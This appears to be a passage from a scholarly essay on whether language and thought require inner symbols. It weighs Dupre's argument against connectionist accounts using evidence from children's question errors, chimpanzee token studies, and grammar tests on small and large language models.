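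On a symbolic theory, the inner word for coffee is the same in thoughts about cups and thoughts about trees, because the symbols around it supply the context, whereas in a network the context changes the representation of coffee itself. Dupre (2022), in *Public language, private language, and subsymbolic theories of mind*, compares symbols to building blocks and a network's representations to mixed paint, which resembles the colours that went into it but doesn't contain them as separate parts.

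The coffee patterns may often have enough in common for the network to respond to them in similar ways, and Smolensky thinks this comes close to what an unchanging symbol would achieve.

### The rule that inserts "do"

Networks are well suited to tasks that depend on many small clues, such as recognising a face in poor light. Grammar seems to be different. Its rules apply to every word of a certain class, however little the word resembles earlier examples. Dupre illustrates this with English negatives:

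| Statement | Correct negative | Incorrect negative |
|---|---|---|
| I ran | I did not run | I ran not |
| I could run | I could not run | I did not could run |
| I can tuna (put it in cans) | I do not can tuna | I can not tuna |

On an explanation that goes back to Chomsky's work in the 1950s, English speakers add "do" to carry the tense:

1. Every main clause has a tense, but tense isn't a separate word, so it has to attach to a verb next to it. In "I ran", it attaches to "run".
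2. In the negative, "not" comes between the tense and "run", so the tense can't attach to the verb.
3. French speakers solve this problem by moving the verb in front of the negative word, as in "Je ne cours pas". In English, only auxiliary verbs such as "could" can move in this way.
4. If there is no auxiliary, English speakers put in "do", which adds no meaning but can carry the tense.

To follow this rule, speakers have to distinguish auxiliary verbs from ordinary ones. They can't do this by sound, because "can" is an auxiliary in "I can swim" but an ordinary verb in "I can tuna". The surrounding words don't affect the rule. When Dupre puts the verb at the end of a long sentence, English speakers still accept "I did not pass the exam" and reject "I passed not the exam", although they have probably never met either version of the long sentence.

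This is easy to explain if the mind has a symbol for the class of ordinary verbs. Once a speaker puts a verb in that class, the rule applies to it in any sentence. A network without such symbols handles a new case based on how much it resembles earlier ones, so it may get a sufficiently unusual case wrong. In 1986, for example, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that had learned to form the past tense of English verbs. Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince then tried it on unusual verbs. According to Dupre, it turned the invented verb "smeej" into "leefloag", whereas an English speaker would say "smeejed".

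Dupre's argument doesn't depend on such mistakes. He grants that a network could match any finite sample of human speech as closely as we like, and today's language models rarely misuse "do". But he thinks a network's success would be accidental, as it would be if all of someone's siblings were vegetarian. No law makes them so, and the next one might eat meat. He holds that a speaker's competence consists of rules that cover every possible case, because linguistic theories that posit such rules explain the most.

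Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity objection, from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), is more general and puts connectionists in a dilemma. If a network's representations have no recurring parts, the network does not explain systematicity. If they do, the network is only the hardware on which a language of thought runs.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that connectionists don't reject structured representations, and point to many attempts to build them in networks. Smolensky tries to avoid both sides of the dilemma by saying that a network's representations do have parts, such as the coffee pattern, but that these are only approximately the same from one thought to the next. He compares symbolic theories to classical mechanics, which approximates the more exact laws of quantum mechanics. His view could explain why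 thought is largely systematic. It could not explain why thought would be perfectly systematic, but people's thought may not be.

A connectionist can also accept that language consists of symbols but deny that the symbols are in the mind. Dupre compares this offloading to human flight. Anatomists don't have to explain how people fly in aeroplanes, because the aeroplane does the flying. Similarly, a theory of the mind might not have to posit symbols in the mind if public language supplies them.

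### Imagined symbols and memorised rules

In 1986, Rumelhart and several colleagues, including Smolensky, used the problem of multiplying 343 by 822 to explain how a mind that mainly recognises patterns could do arithmetic. Few people can see the answer at a glance, but someone who writes one number under the other can see the first step, that 2 times 3 is 6. They write down the 6 and can then see what to do next. Writing the steps down turns one hard problem into a series of easy ones, and the only numerals involved are those on the page.

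With practice, people can do simple sums by imagining the page. Rumelhart and colleagues thought that people also solve some logic problems by imagining diagrams, and that they follow their own silent instructions much as they would follow someone else's. The researchers called this use of language "a kind of internalization of an external representational format". Dupre cites this phrase as an early expression of the idea behind offloading.

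Rumelhart and colleagues need not concede that imagining the page puts symbols in the mind. As Langland-Hassan argues about inner speech, imagining something doesn't put an instance of it in one's head. Imagining a 6 could be a pattern of activity like the one that occurs when a person sees a 6, and this pattern could differ a little from one column of the sum to the next. Rumelhart and colleagues' proposal also fits the fact that people find long multiplication hard without paper. It is less helpful for grammar, since children don't learn to say "I did not run" by working through steps on a page.

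Smolensky developed the idea of self-instruction in more detail. He distinguished the "intuitive processor", a network on which people rely for perception, practised skills and fluent speech, from the "conscious rule interpreter", which they use to follow rules they have learned in words. A learner driver, for example, may remember the rule "If the light is red, stop". On Smolensky's account, the rule works as follows:

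1. The network stores the whole sentence as a pattern of activity.
2. When the driver sees a red light, the part of the pattern for "the light is red" becomes active, and the network's memory fills in the rest.
3. The driver's ability to understand language turns "stop" into an action.
4. Each time this happens, the weights change slightly. Eventually the red light leads directly to braking, before the sentence has time to come to mind.

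The account explains why beginners tend to follow one instruction at a time, and why experts often no longer think of the rules they once learned. It also applies outside language, since a pianist who remembers a series of notes can use them in the same way.

Smolensky comes closer than Rumelhart to conceding inner symbols, because he says that memorised rules are largely independent of context. But he concedes little, since the rules are patterns in a network that follows them only approximately, and they play a role only while someone is consciously applying them. The rule interpreter also doesn't solve the problem of "do", because most English speakers have never heard the rule for it, and the third step assumes a mind that already understands sentences. Smolensky accepts that connectionists still have to explain how a network understands language.

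### Dennett's symbolic machine

Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, asks how a connectionist system could "grow a symbolic system on top of itself". He starts with a child whose mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" The child may not understand the words at first, but repeats them near the stove and elsewhere. The sounds become familiar, and the child gradually connects them with certain situations. Dennett suggests that children get into the habit of commenting on what they do before they fully understand their own comments.

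These half-understood words can then serve as labels. Dennett compares them to the marks someone might make while searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key. A tick on each searched box saves the person from looking in it twice, but a faint smudge wouldn't work, because a box might have had one already. Words, like ticks, make good labels because they are distinctive and easy to recognise. The child can also call a word to mind when the stove isn't there, compare it with other words, and think about what it applies to. Later the child can drop the sound and keep only the label, which Dennett thinks is what a concept is. In his example, a polar bear knows a great deal about how to deal with snow but can't consider snow in general, because it has no label that it can separate from its skills.

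According to Dupre, Dennett argues elsewhere that public language reorganises a connectionist mind so radically that it implements a "virtual classical system". A virtual machine is a computer simulated by a program on another computer, as when a laptop runs games by imitating an old console. If Dennett is right, a person who has learned English has a symbolic machine that runs on a network. On this view the mind does have inner symbols, so Dupre's objection to offloading doesn't apply.

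Dennett's view also comes closer than the others to the claim that people think in public language, because on his account the first inner symbols are words. He differs from Fodor mainly over where the symbols come from. Fodor thinks people need a language of thought to learn English, while Dennett thinks they acquire inner symbols by learning English.

The weak point is the step from repeating words to understanding them. Dennett calls his own story about the child a "laughably crude sketch". He also quotes an objection from Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who thought he had the order backwards. In their view, people can learn language because the human mind can already redescribe its own knowledge in more usable forms. Dennett replies that this ability may itself develop as a child learns to speak. Even if he is right, his story doesn't explain how a child with a stock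 of labels learns the grammar needed to combine them.

### Words as outside aids

Clark has developed the idea of offloading most extensively. As Dupre describes his view, public language adds to what a connectionist mind can do without fundamentally changing how it works. The mind still recognises and completes patterns, and words and sentences give it new ones to work on. Clark writes that the code of public language is "especially apt to be co-opted for more private purposes". He doesn't accept that the mind has inner symbols, because on his view only the words themselves are symbols.

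The rule for "do" would then belong to English, and English speakers' minds would approximate it. This explains why their speech seems to follow a rule, but children would have to learn the rule from the public language, and Dupre argues that they couldn't.

Lupyan thinks of words as cues. On this view, the word "triangle" pushes the hearer's mind into a certain state rather than calling up a fixed inner symbol. The state varies with the context but is likely to emphasise what triangles have in common. Lupyan and the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen say that language "programs" the mind in this way. On this view, words can change a network's activity without adding symbols to it, much as a program can change what a computer does without adding parts.

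Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that human thinking doesn't look much like the manipulation of symbols. People treat some examples as better than others even for concepts with strict definitions, such as "odd", "even" and "triangle". They also find a simple rule for sorting objects easier to learn if its features are easy to name. This would be surprising if everyone already had an inner symbol for each feature. But a believer in Mentalese could reply that names help people remember which features they have already considered, much as number words help people remember a quantity.

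Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum objected that networks only simulate thoughts with parts. Lupyan answers that people may only simulate such thoughts too. He accepts much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn said about networks but denies that it is a reason to think the mind is different from a network.

### Chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different"

One of Clark's examples comes from an experiment with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee sees two identical shoes and then has to choose between two identical apples and an eraser paired with a padlock. The apples are the right choice because, like the shoes, they are the same as each other. The chimpanzee has to match the relations between the objects rather than the objects themselves, since apples don't look like shoes.

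In *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) gave this task to three chimpanzees that had experience with tokens but no training in language. These animals had learned to choose a heart-shaped token when they saw two identical objects and a diagonal bar when they saw two different ones, according to *Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same-Different Relations by Monkeys, Apes and Children* (Thompson, Rattermann and Oden, 2001). A fourth chimpanzee, Sarah, had learned to use strings of symbols in earlier research by the psychologist David Premack. A fifth had no training with tokens or language.

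| Chimpanzees | Earlier training | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Three without language training | Tokens for "same" and "different" | 91%, 81% and 84% |
| Sarah | Strings of symbols | 81% |
| One other | Neither | 53% |

Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The experimenters rewarded the four successful chimpanzees whichever pair they chose, so the animals couldn't have learned the right answers from the rewards. The chimpanzees also did well with the first set of objects. Thompson and colleagues concluded that experience with tokens made the difference, "and not language per se".

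The chimpanzees could probably notice sameness before they learned the tokens. In an earlier study, infant chimpanzees failed the matching task but spent less time handling a new pair of objects if it showed the same relation as the previous pair. They seem to have noticed the relation without being able to use it. The experimenters suggest that tokens make the relation easier to use. If two shoes remind a chimpanzee of the heart, and two apples do too, it only has to match one heart with another.

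Clark draws a similar conclusion. In Dupre's summary, Clark holds that the objects normally take all of a chimpanzee's attention, and that a token works as a tag that draws attention to the relation between them. The chimpanzee still only looks for patterns, but the tag gives it one it would otherwise have missed.

The tokens were absent during the test, which is a difficulty for Clark. If the chimpanzees used them at all, they used them from memory. Clark could say that they imagined an outside object, as Rumelhart and colleagues suggested people do with numerals. But if the same remembered heart stands for sameness among shoes and among apples, it begins to look like a symbol that recurs unchanged. Alternatively, the training may have left the animals with a lasting habit of attending to relations, so that they didn't need even remembered tokens in the test. The results are compatible with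 all of these explanations.

Other studies suggest that tokens are neither always sufficient nor always necessary. Macaques learned to choose a circle for identical pairs and a triangle for mismatched pairs, but still failed to match relations. In a study of children aged 18 to 24 months, those who only played with the tokens improved as much as those who learned what the tokens stood for. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues found in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (2011) that capuchins could learn to match relations. Thompson himself, working with the psychologist Joël Fagot, later reached the same conclusion about baboons, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*.

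Tokens may therefore do more to speed up learning than to make it possible. Christie and Gentner (2014) note that chimpanzees with symbolic training can pass the task in as few as 32 trials, whereas Thompson, Rattermann and Oden mention chimpanzees without such training that may have needed thousands of trials.

Words for relations can also make a large difference to children. In one study, a child and an experimenter each had three objects arranged by size. The experimenter put a sticker under one of hers, and the child had to look under the object in the same position in their own set, although another object in that set looked more like the experimenter's. Three-year-olds chose correctly 54 per cent of the time with plain objects and 32 per cent with colourful ones. Other three-year-olds, who had learned to call the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby", chose correctly 89 and 79 per cent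 of the time.

All this supports Clark's claim that labels can help a mind find patterns. It doesn't help him much with grammar, because the heart and bar tokens don't combine into sentences. Even if each word of a language works like one of these tokens, the rule for "do" depends on classes of words and word order.

### Whether language consists of symbols

These proposals mostly assume that language is discrete, or made up of separate units that can recur unchanged. Lupyan thinks scholars may exaggerate this discreteness because they spend so much time with written text. He cites evidence that, among children, only those who can read can count the words in a spoken sentence. He argues that if thoughts consisted of discrete parts and words simply expressed those parts, any speaker should be able to count the words.

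This may show only that reading makes people aware of the units they already use. English speakers who can't read still say "I did not run" and not "I ran not", so they distinguish verbs from negative words whether or not they can count them. If Lupyan is right that speech isn't discrete, offloading becomes harder to defend. People could still borrow discrete symbols from writing, but communities without writing also speak languages with grammar, and they would have no such symbols to borrow.

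The cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater go further and deny that speakers follow fully general rules. In a 2016 book that Dupre discusses, they consider the sentence "Bulldogs bulldogs bulldogs fight fight fight". By the usual rules of English, "bulldogs bulldogs fight" can mean bulldogs that other bulldogs fight, so "Bulldogs bulldogs fight fight" means that those bulldogs fight too. Applying the same rule again gives the longer sentence. It has the same structure as "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked", which most linguists consider grammatical but too hard to understand.

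A network that has learned from ordinary speech would be very unlikely to accept the bulldogs sentence, because people hardly ever say the same noun three times in a row. Christiansen and Chater don't see this as a fault in the network. The sentence sounds wrong to most people, and from this they conclude that it isn't English. Working through the rules can persuade someone that it is grammatical, but Christiansen and Chater regard this as reasoning about language, which goes beyond the ordinary ability to speak it.

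Dupre replies that this confuses what people can be persuaded of with what follows from their competence. Everyone agrees that English speakers can form phrases like "bulldogs that bulldogs fight". If the rule for forming them doesn't limit how often speakers can apply it, the long sentence is English even if nobody can be persuaded that it is.

However, Christiansen and Chater deny that speakers have a rule without limits. Speakers who can form such a phrase once may have learned something that covers only cases fairly similar to ones they have heard. The agreed facts about short phrases don't settle this, so Dupre has to rely on the success of theories with general rules. Those theories have an advantage with "do", because speakers extend the pattern to new verbs and complicated sentences. In the bulldogs example, a general rule predicts an ability that speakers never show, so its supporters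 have to appeal to limited memory to explain why speakers don't show it.

If Christiansen and Chater are right, a mind without symbols could know everything there is to know about English, so connectionists don't need offloading. But English would then have no fully general rules for such a mind to borrow.

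## Whether children could take grammar from what they hear

If the symbols of English lie outside the mind, children have to find them in the speech around them. Dupre argues that a mind without symbols couldn't do this:

1. If the grammar of a language lies outside the mind, children can use it only if they can detect it.
2. The rules of grammar apply to categories, such as auxiliary verbs, and nothing that children can hear reliably marks the members of these categories.
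3. So children can sort words into the categories only if they bring the categories with them.
4. To have a category that works the same way in every sentence is to have an inner symbol that recurs unchanged.
5. Therefore, children need inner symbols to acquire a grammar, and public language can't take their place.

The argument is about grammar, whereas Clark and Lupyan write mostly about the benefits of individual words. A child can hear the word "triangle", but can't hear whether "can" is an auxiliary or an ordinary verb. Dupre gives several more examples of rules that seem to depend on something inaudible:

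- English speakers ask "Who will Nasrin kick the ball to?" but not "Who will Nasrin kick the ball if throws it?" Linguists explain this by distinguishing a verb's arguments, such as the person who receives the ball, from optional additions, such as the "if" clause.
- "Two students read every book" can mean that the same two students read all the books, or that each book had its own two readers. "Two students read no books" has only one meaning.
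- The composer's family are "the Bachs", with the "s" of "cats" and not the "z" sound of "bugs", even for speakers who end "Bach" with a German consonant that English lacks.

The last example is the weakest. The choice between "s" and "z" depends on whether the vocal cords vibrate during the preceding sound, and people can hear that. A network that treats new sounds like similar old ones would probably get "Bachs" right.

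### Devitt on structure outside the head

Speech reaches a child's ear only as vibrating air. People pronounce the same word differently, and some words sound alike. Dupre therefore suspects that people impose grammar on what they hear, and that it isn't in the environment at all.

The philosopher Michael Devitt disagrees. In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), he argued that "linguistics is not part of psychology" (quoted in Slezak, *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*). He thinks linguists should study a "linguistic reality" made up of the sentences people speak and write. In his view, a noise can be a verb because of its relations to other expressions and to speakers' minds, and convention fixes what kind of expression it is. Similarly, a piece of paper is a banknote because of how people treat such paper, and no chemical test would show that it is one.

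Slezak objects that this limits linguists to recording what people produce, when they want to understand the system behind it. Dupre doesn't need to settle that dispute, because he grants that the environment contains verbs and auxiliaries and replies that children might still be unable to detect them. Similarly, we can see how tall someone is, but not what they do for a living or whether they have a sister.

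This comparison also suggests an answer to Dupre. We can't see that a stranger is an accountant, but we could find out by following them for a week. A child can't hear that "could" is an auxiliary, but over thousands of sentences might notice that "could", "will" and "must" come before "not" and begin questions, while "eat" and "sleep" don't. Speech contains these patterns, and subsymbolic systems are good at finding patterns.

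Dupre would reply that such clues sometimes fail, whereas a speaker's rules cover every possible case. The second step of the argument therefore depends on his view of what speakers know. He also gives an example that seems to avoid this difficulty, because it involves a structure that doesn't occur in the speech around the child.

### "Who do you think who is in the box?"

English-speaking adults ask "Who do you think is in the box?" In 1994 the linguists Rosalind Thornton and Stephen Crain reported that some children say "Who do you think who is in the box?" In studies of this kind, the child watches something happen while a puppet hides, then asks the puppet what it thinks happened. According to Dupre, a third of the children tested asked questions like this. Lutken (2021), in *Cross-Linguistic Investigations of Syntactic Creativity Errors in Children's Wh-Questions*, says that Thornton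 and Crain reported on 15 children, so a third would be five.

Some dialects of German allow a question to contain the word for "who" twice, as in "Wen glaubst du, wen sie getroffen hat?" ("Who do you think she met?"). On the theory that question words move to the front of a sentence in short steps, "who" stops at the beginning of the inner clause on its way. These German speakers pronounce it there as well as at the front, while English-speaking adults pronounce it only at the front.

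Dupre infers that the children have built a structure with a stopping place for "who", although nobody around them pronounces a word there. Devitt's conventions can't explain this, since English has no convention of saying "who" twice. If the structure isn't in the environment, the children must have supplied it themselves.

Later researchers confirmed that children ask these questions, but many doubt that the children have a German-like grammar. In *Cognitive inhibition explains children's production of medial wh-phrases*, Liter, Grolla and Lidz (2022) analysed questions that 79 children, mostly between three and a half and six years old, asked a puppet after watching short cartoons. More than half of the children (42) put in an extra question word at least once, but only 124 of the 1,352 questions (9 per cent) contained one. Even the child who did it most often did it only about half the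 time.

Liter and colleagues think these children already have the adult grammar, but sometimes fail to stop themselves from repeating the question word when it becomes active again in memory at the inner clause. To test this, the researchers asked the children to name the things in a picture book as fast as they could, but not to name any animals. The odds that a question would contain an extra question word were 2.7 times as high for children who named an animal as for those who didn't. A mistaken grammar wouldn't obviously explain this link. The analysis didn't include age, so the children who made both mistakes may have been younger. However, motor skill also improves with age, and two tests of it didn't help predict the extra words.

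Children make the same error in Dutch, French and Spanish, and *The Development of Language and Its Interaction with Other Aspects of Cognition* attributes the error in Brazilian Portuguese to weak inhibition as well. Some of the children's questions fit no known language. One child in Thornton's research asked, "Which Smurf do you think who has roller skates on?" As far as Liter and colleagues know, no language combines "which Smurf" with "who" in this way, so the child can't have borrowed it from a grammar other people use.

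Lutken tested the idea of a German-like grammar more directly. Thirty children helped the characters in a story by asking them questions. A fairy supplied the opening words, such as "What do you believe…". The children put in an extra question word 22 per cent of the time. Three children did so in more than three-quarters of their questions, and 20 did so in less than a quarter.

If a few children had a German-like grammar, they should also misunderstand certain English questions. They should answer "How did the boy say what he caught?" with "a fish", as if the question were "What did the boy say he caught?" Some children do answer this way, but Lutken found no correlation between making this mistake and adding extra question words. Both seemed related to limits on children's working memory. German-speaking children also performed much like English-speaking ones, although the two groups were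 learning different grammars.

Adults can also make the mistake when interpreting questions. Lutken and Stromswold (2024), in *Adults Behaving Childishly*, gave American students long stories followed by questions such as "Why did Arthur report who he invited?" In two experiments, the students chose the German-style answer (the person Arthur said he had invited) 13.5 and 9.3 per cent of the time. Children had given such answers to simpler stories 16 per cent of the time. The students were native speakers of English, so the mistake doesn't require a foreign grammar. The experiments didn't test whether adults under strain would also say "who" twice.

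Children might also be asking two questions in a row, such as "What do you think? What is in the box?" Lutken suspects that the prompts in the earlier studies encouraged this. In 38 cases in Lutken's study, word order could show whether the child was asking a separate question. In more than half of these, the child used the order of a separate question, as in "what should we look for" instead of "what we should look for". This isn't conclusive, because children sometimes use that order inside longer sentences too, and did so 27 per cent of the time in another study.

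Dupre could accept much of this and still say that the children's slips reveal hidden structure. Liter and colleagues assume that the question word becomes active again at the inner clause because the grammar puts a silent copy there. If so, children have a structure they can't have heard, whether or not they are supposed to pronounce the copy.

But Liter and colleagues also point out that English often puts question words at the start of an inner clause, as in "Do you know what time it is?" A child who has heard "Who do you think…" and "Do you know who is in the box?" has heard both halves of the puzzling question "Who do you think who is in the box?" A mind that completes patterns could join them without any silent copy. Because the new question consists of ordinary pieces of English, it is weaker evidence against offloading than Dupre suggests.

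The Meaning First approach, which 三藤 used to defend the identification hypothesis, offers another explanation. Guasti, Alexiadou and Sauerland (2023), in *Undercompression errors as evidence for conceptual primitives*, propose that children say aloud parts of a thought that adults have learned to leave out. On this account, the mind builds structures before it has any language, and some animals can build them too. Dupre would then be right that children have inner symbols, but the symbols would belong first to thought rather than to language.

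### Learning verbs and numbers

Defenders of offloading sometimes say that children "bootstrap" their way to a grammar. Psychologists use this word for learning in which children combine what they already know with limited evidence to learn something they couldn't learn from the evidence alone. Dupre examines two well-developed accounts of such learning to see whether children could also learn grammar this way.

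The psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed that children learn what verbs mean by attending to the sentences in which the verbs occur, as well as to what happens when people use them. She called this process syntactic bootstrapping. Watching events isn't enough, because "think" and "hope" describe nothing visible, and "give" and "receive" describe the same event.

In an example from the linguist Jeffrey Lidz, a child sees Arturo hit a window, which breaks, and hears an unfamiliar verb. The verb might describe the blow or the damage. English speakers say both "Arturo broke the window" and "The window broke". They also say "Arturo punched the window", but never "The window punched". A child who has heard the new verb in both kinds of sentence can infer that it describes a change in the window and not just contact with it.

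Susan Carey's account concerns number. No child ever perceives that there is no largest number. To avoid Fodor's objection to learning concepts by testing hypotheses, Carey describes another way of acquiring number concepts:

1. Children can recognise sets of up to about four objects without counting.
2. They memorise "one, two, three, four, five" and so on as if it were a nonsense rhyme.
3. They connect the first few words with small sets, one word at a time. For a while, a child can hand over one toy on request but only guesses when asked for two or more.
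4. They notice that the next word in the rhyme goes with one more object, and extend this to all the words they have memorised.

Dupre observes that both accounts begin with a structure the child can already perceive. In Carey's account, the child hears the number words in order because adults recite them. In Gleitman's, the child can tell which sentences a verb occurs in, provided the child already recognises the relevant types of word and phrase. In both, the child then has to work out what the parts of the structure mean. A child learning a grammar, however, has to find the structure itself.

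The objection is convincing for Gleitman's account, which presupposes some grammar and so can't explain where grammar comes from. Other forms of bootstrapping might escape it. Children might, for instance, reverse Gleitman's process by first learning some words for things and actions, then grouping those words by meaning and noticing where each group occurs in sentences. That might give them rough versions of "noun" and "verb". It would help less with auxiliaries, since nothing in the world corresponds to "did" in "I did not run".

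### Clark on predicting speech

In *Surfing Uncertainty* (2015), Clark gives his own, more general account of learning, in which the mind constantly predicts what it will perceive next and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Such a mind needs no teacher, because what it perceives next shows whether the prediction was right. Clark calls this "bootstrap heaven". He thinks a child who kept trying to predict what people say would end up with a model of their grammar.

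Dupre replies that a learner can correct a prediction only by recognising what happened. Suppose a child predicts that the next word will be an ordinary verb. To check this, the child has to recognise the word as an ordinary verb or as something else, which is the ability Clark needed to explain.

This would be a serious objection if children had to predict grammatical categories, but they could predict words or sounds instead. A child who expects "milk" and hears "juice" can tell the prediction was wrong without classifying either word as a noun. Categories could develop later, because treating similar words alike makes speech easier to predict. Clark's learner, like Carey's and Gleitman's, would then start with something children can perceive.

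Dupre's better argument against Clark is that a learner of this kind may rely on clues that work only by accident. In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen presented a simple model that learned which pairs of words tend to occur together. It correctly preferred "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" to "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?", so it seemed to have learned how English speakers form questions. In 2008 Kam and colleagues found that it mostly relied on the pair "who is", which is common because people say things like "Who is that?" When they removed this clue, the model did much worse.

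Dupre acknowledges that the model was very simple. Its failure shows that counting pairs of words isn't enough, but a learner that kept track of longer stretches of speech might do better. The large networks that now learn to predict text are a much stronger test of Clark's proposal.

### How far the argument reaches

Dupre assumes that mainstream generative grammar correctly describes what speakers know. Christiansen and Chater reject this assumption. In their view, a child who recognises auxiliaries by the words around them may have learned all there is to learn, even if a strange sentence occasionally confuses the child.

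Defenders of offloading are in a more awkward position, because they accept that language is a system of symbols and rules. They can still say that the rules belong to the public language and that each speaker only approximates them. The child then wouldn't need categories that work the same way in every sentence, and the fourth step of Dupre's argument wouldn't apply. But defenders of offloading would then have to give up the standard view of linguistic competence, as Christiansen and Chater do.

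Children might also have inner symbols but acquire them from speech. A network might start without recurring symbols and develop them as it learned. Dupre would count the result as a symbolic system that happens to run on a network, so offloading would still not be needed to explain where the symbols are. But the third step of the argument would be false, because the children would have formed the categories rather than started with them. This would be a problem for Dupre's defence of the identification hypothesis, which answers Fodor's regress by denying that children learn the grammar of their internal language.

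Even if every step is correct, the argument establishes only that the system people use for language contains symbols. Dupre concludes that "at least some aspects of the mind" require them, and grants that symbolic models seem badly suited to many other capacities. Someone might use symbols to put "did" in the right place without using any to decide whom to trust. The brain areas that respond to sentences are barely active when people find rules in lists of digits, so any symbols those areas contain may play no part in such reasoning.

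We would need a further premise to conclude that people also think in symbols. The identification hypothesis would supply one, but Dupre's defence of it assumes that there is a language of thought, so we can't use it to persuade someone who doubts that thinking involves symbols.

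## What neural networks trained on text show

Dupre's examples of failed subsymbolic learning were two early models, the past-tense network of 1986 and the 2005 model of question formation. He wrote that all such systems had so far made bad predictions, but that rule-based ones had too. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since become fluent in English. They are a much better test of whether a system that starts without grammatical symbols can learn grammar from public language. They also bear on Clark and Lupyan's view that public language can extend what such a system does.

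A language model learns by predicting text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next, and a program adjusts the network's weights to make the actual continuation more probable. The network isn't given labels showing which words are nouns or auxiliaries. Most current models are transformers, in which a word starts with the same representation wherever it occurs and each layer modifies that representation using information from other words. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the representation of "it" takes in information from "class".

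### Grammar in large models

To test a model's grammar, researchers usually compare the probabilities it assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. After "The keys to the cabinet", "are" should be more probable than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that modern models pass such tests for a wide range of constructions. Memorised sentences can't explain all of this, because some networks that were trained only on text in which subjects stood next to their verbs still made the verbs agree when other words came between them.

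The training task also matters. English speakers turn "The boy who can swim is crying" into a question by moving "is", the auxiliary of the main clause, rather than "can", which comes first. In 2018, researchers trained networks to convert statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order instead of structure. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which networks learned a structural rule from the same data when given a more realistic training task. The failure of the 2005 model therefore shows little about subsymbolic learners in general.

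Some linguists in Chomsky's tradition remain unimpressed. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) calls the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and analyse strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald reconstruct the reasoning behind such dismissals:

1. A language is a system that generates sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models learn statistical facts about strings of words.
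3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that such facts can't capture a system of this kind.
4. Therefore, language models don't capture language.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that Chomsky's argument worked against the simple models of his day, which couldn't distinguish an improbable grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical string. A system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as children learn more than sounds from the speech they hear. They don't want to replace linguistic theory with language models, because the models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) adds that it is unscientific to judge the models by how well they fit one theory.

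One of the critics' tests resembles the sentence about bulldogs that fight. A model has to pretend that "glart" can refer to a group of alien creatures and to the action of pleasing, and then say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald weren't sure how to answer this themselves, but found that recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude answered very well. They caution that a model may use one mechanism to answer questions about grammar and another to produce ordinary text.

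Dupre had already granted that a network could match any finite sample of speech, so fluency alone doesn't refute him. But he also argued that learners can't find grammatical categories unless they already have them, and large models have learned something that functions much like those categories. To save the argument, he would have to appeal to how little speech children hear, or to what the networks contain after training.

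### Learning from as much text as a child hears

Large models train on trillions of words, whereas estimates of what children hear by the age of five range from 6 to 60 million. This difference matters for the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children must have innate constraints specific to language, because what they hear is compatible with many grammars and yet they reliably acquire the right one. A network that needs thousands of childhoods' worth of text to learn grammar doesn't show that children could learn it without such constraints.

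The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good models on little text, offers a fairer test. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results on BLiMP, a broad test of English grammar that uses pairs of sentences. The best model it reviews gets 81 per cent of the pairs right after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, while individual people get about 90 per cent. But the networks had advantages over children. Most went through their training text several times, and only about a fifth of the best model's text was transcribed speech.

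BLiMP mainly tests constructions that are easy to find in any large body of text. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, concentrated on four that linguists consider hard to learn from experience:

- **Questions:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical, but "Did the man who read the book will leave?" isn't.
- **Islands:** "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is grammatical, but "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" isn't, because "what" has left a relative clause.
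- **Reflexives:** "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, but it can't end in "himself".
- **"Wanna":** People say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

About three-quarters of the training text was transcribed speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children. The researchers removed sentences that would have shown the correct rules directly, so the networks had only indirect evidence to learn from. For comparison, they trained a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model favoured the grammatical sentence, where guessing would score 50.

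| Construction | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Simple model, 10 million words | Simple model, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56 | 54 | 61 | 57 |
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 58 | 61 |
| Reflexives | 53 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 85 | 77 | 75 |

The transformers did better than chance on all four constructions after only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that innate syntax is the only way to reach such generalizations. Their results for reflexives support them, since the transformer improved with more text while the simple model stayed below chance. The results for islands also support them. But the simple model, which tracks only five words at a time, did better than the transformer on questions and, at 10 million words, about as well on "wanna". A score above chance on these two constructions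 is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything about grammatical structure.

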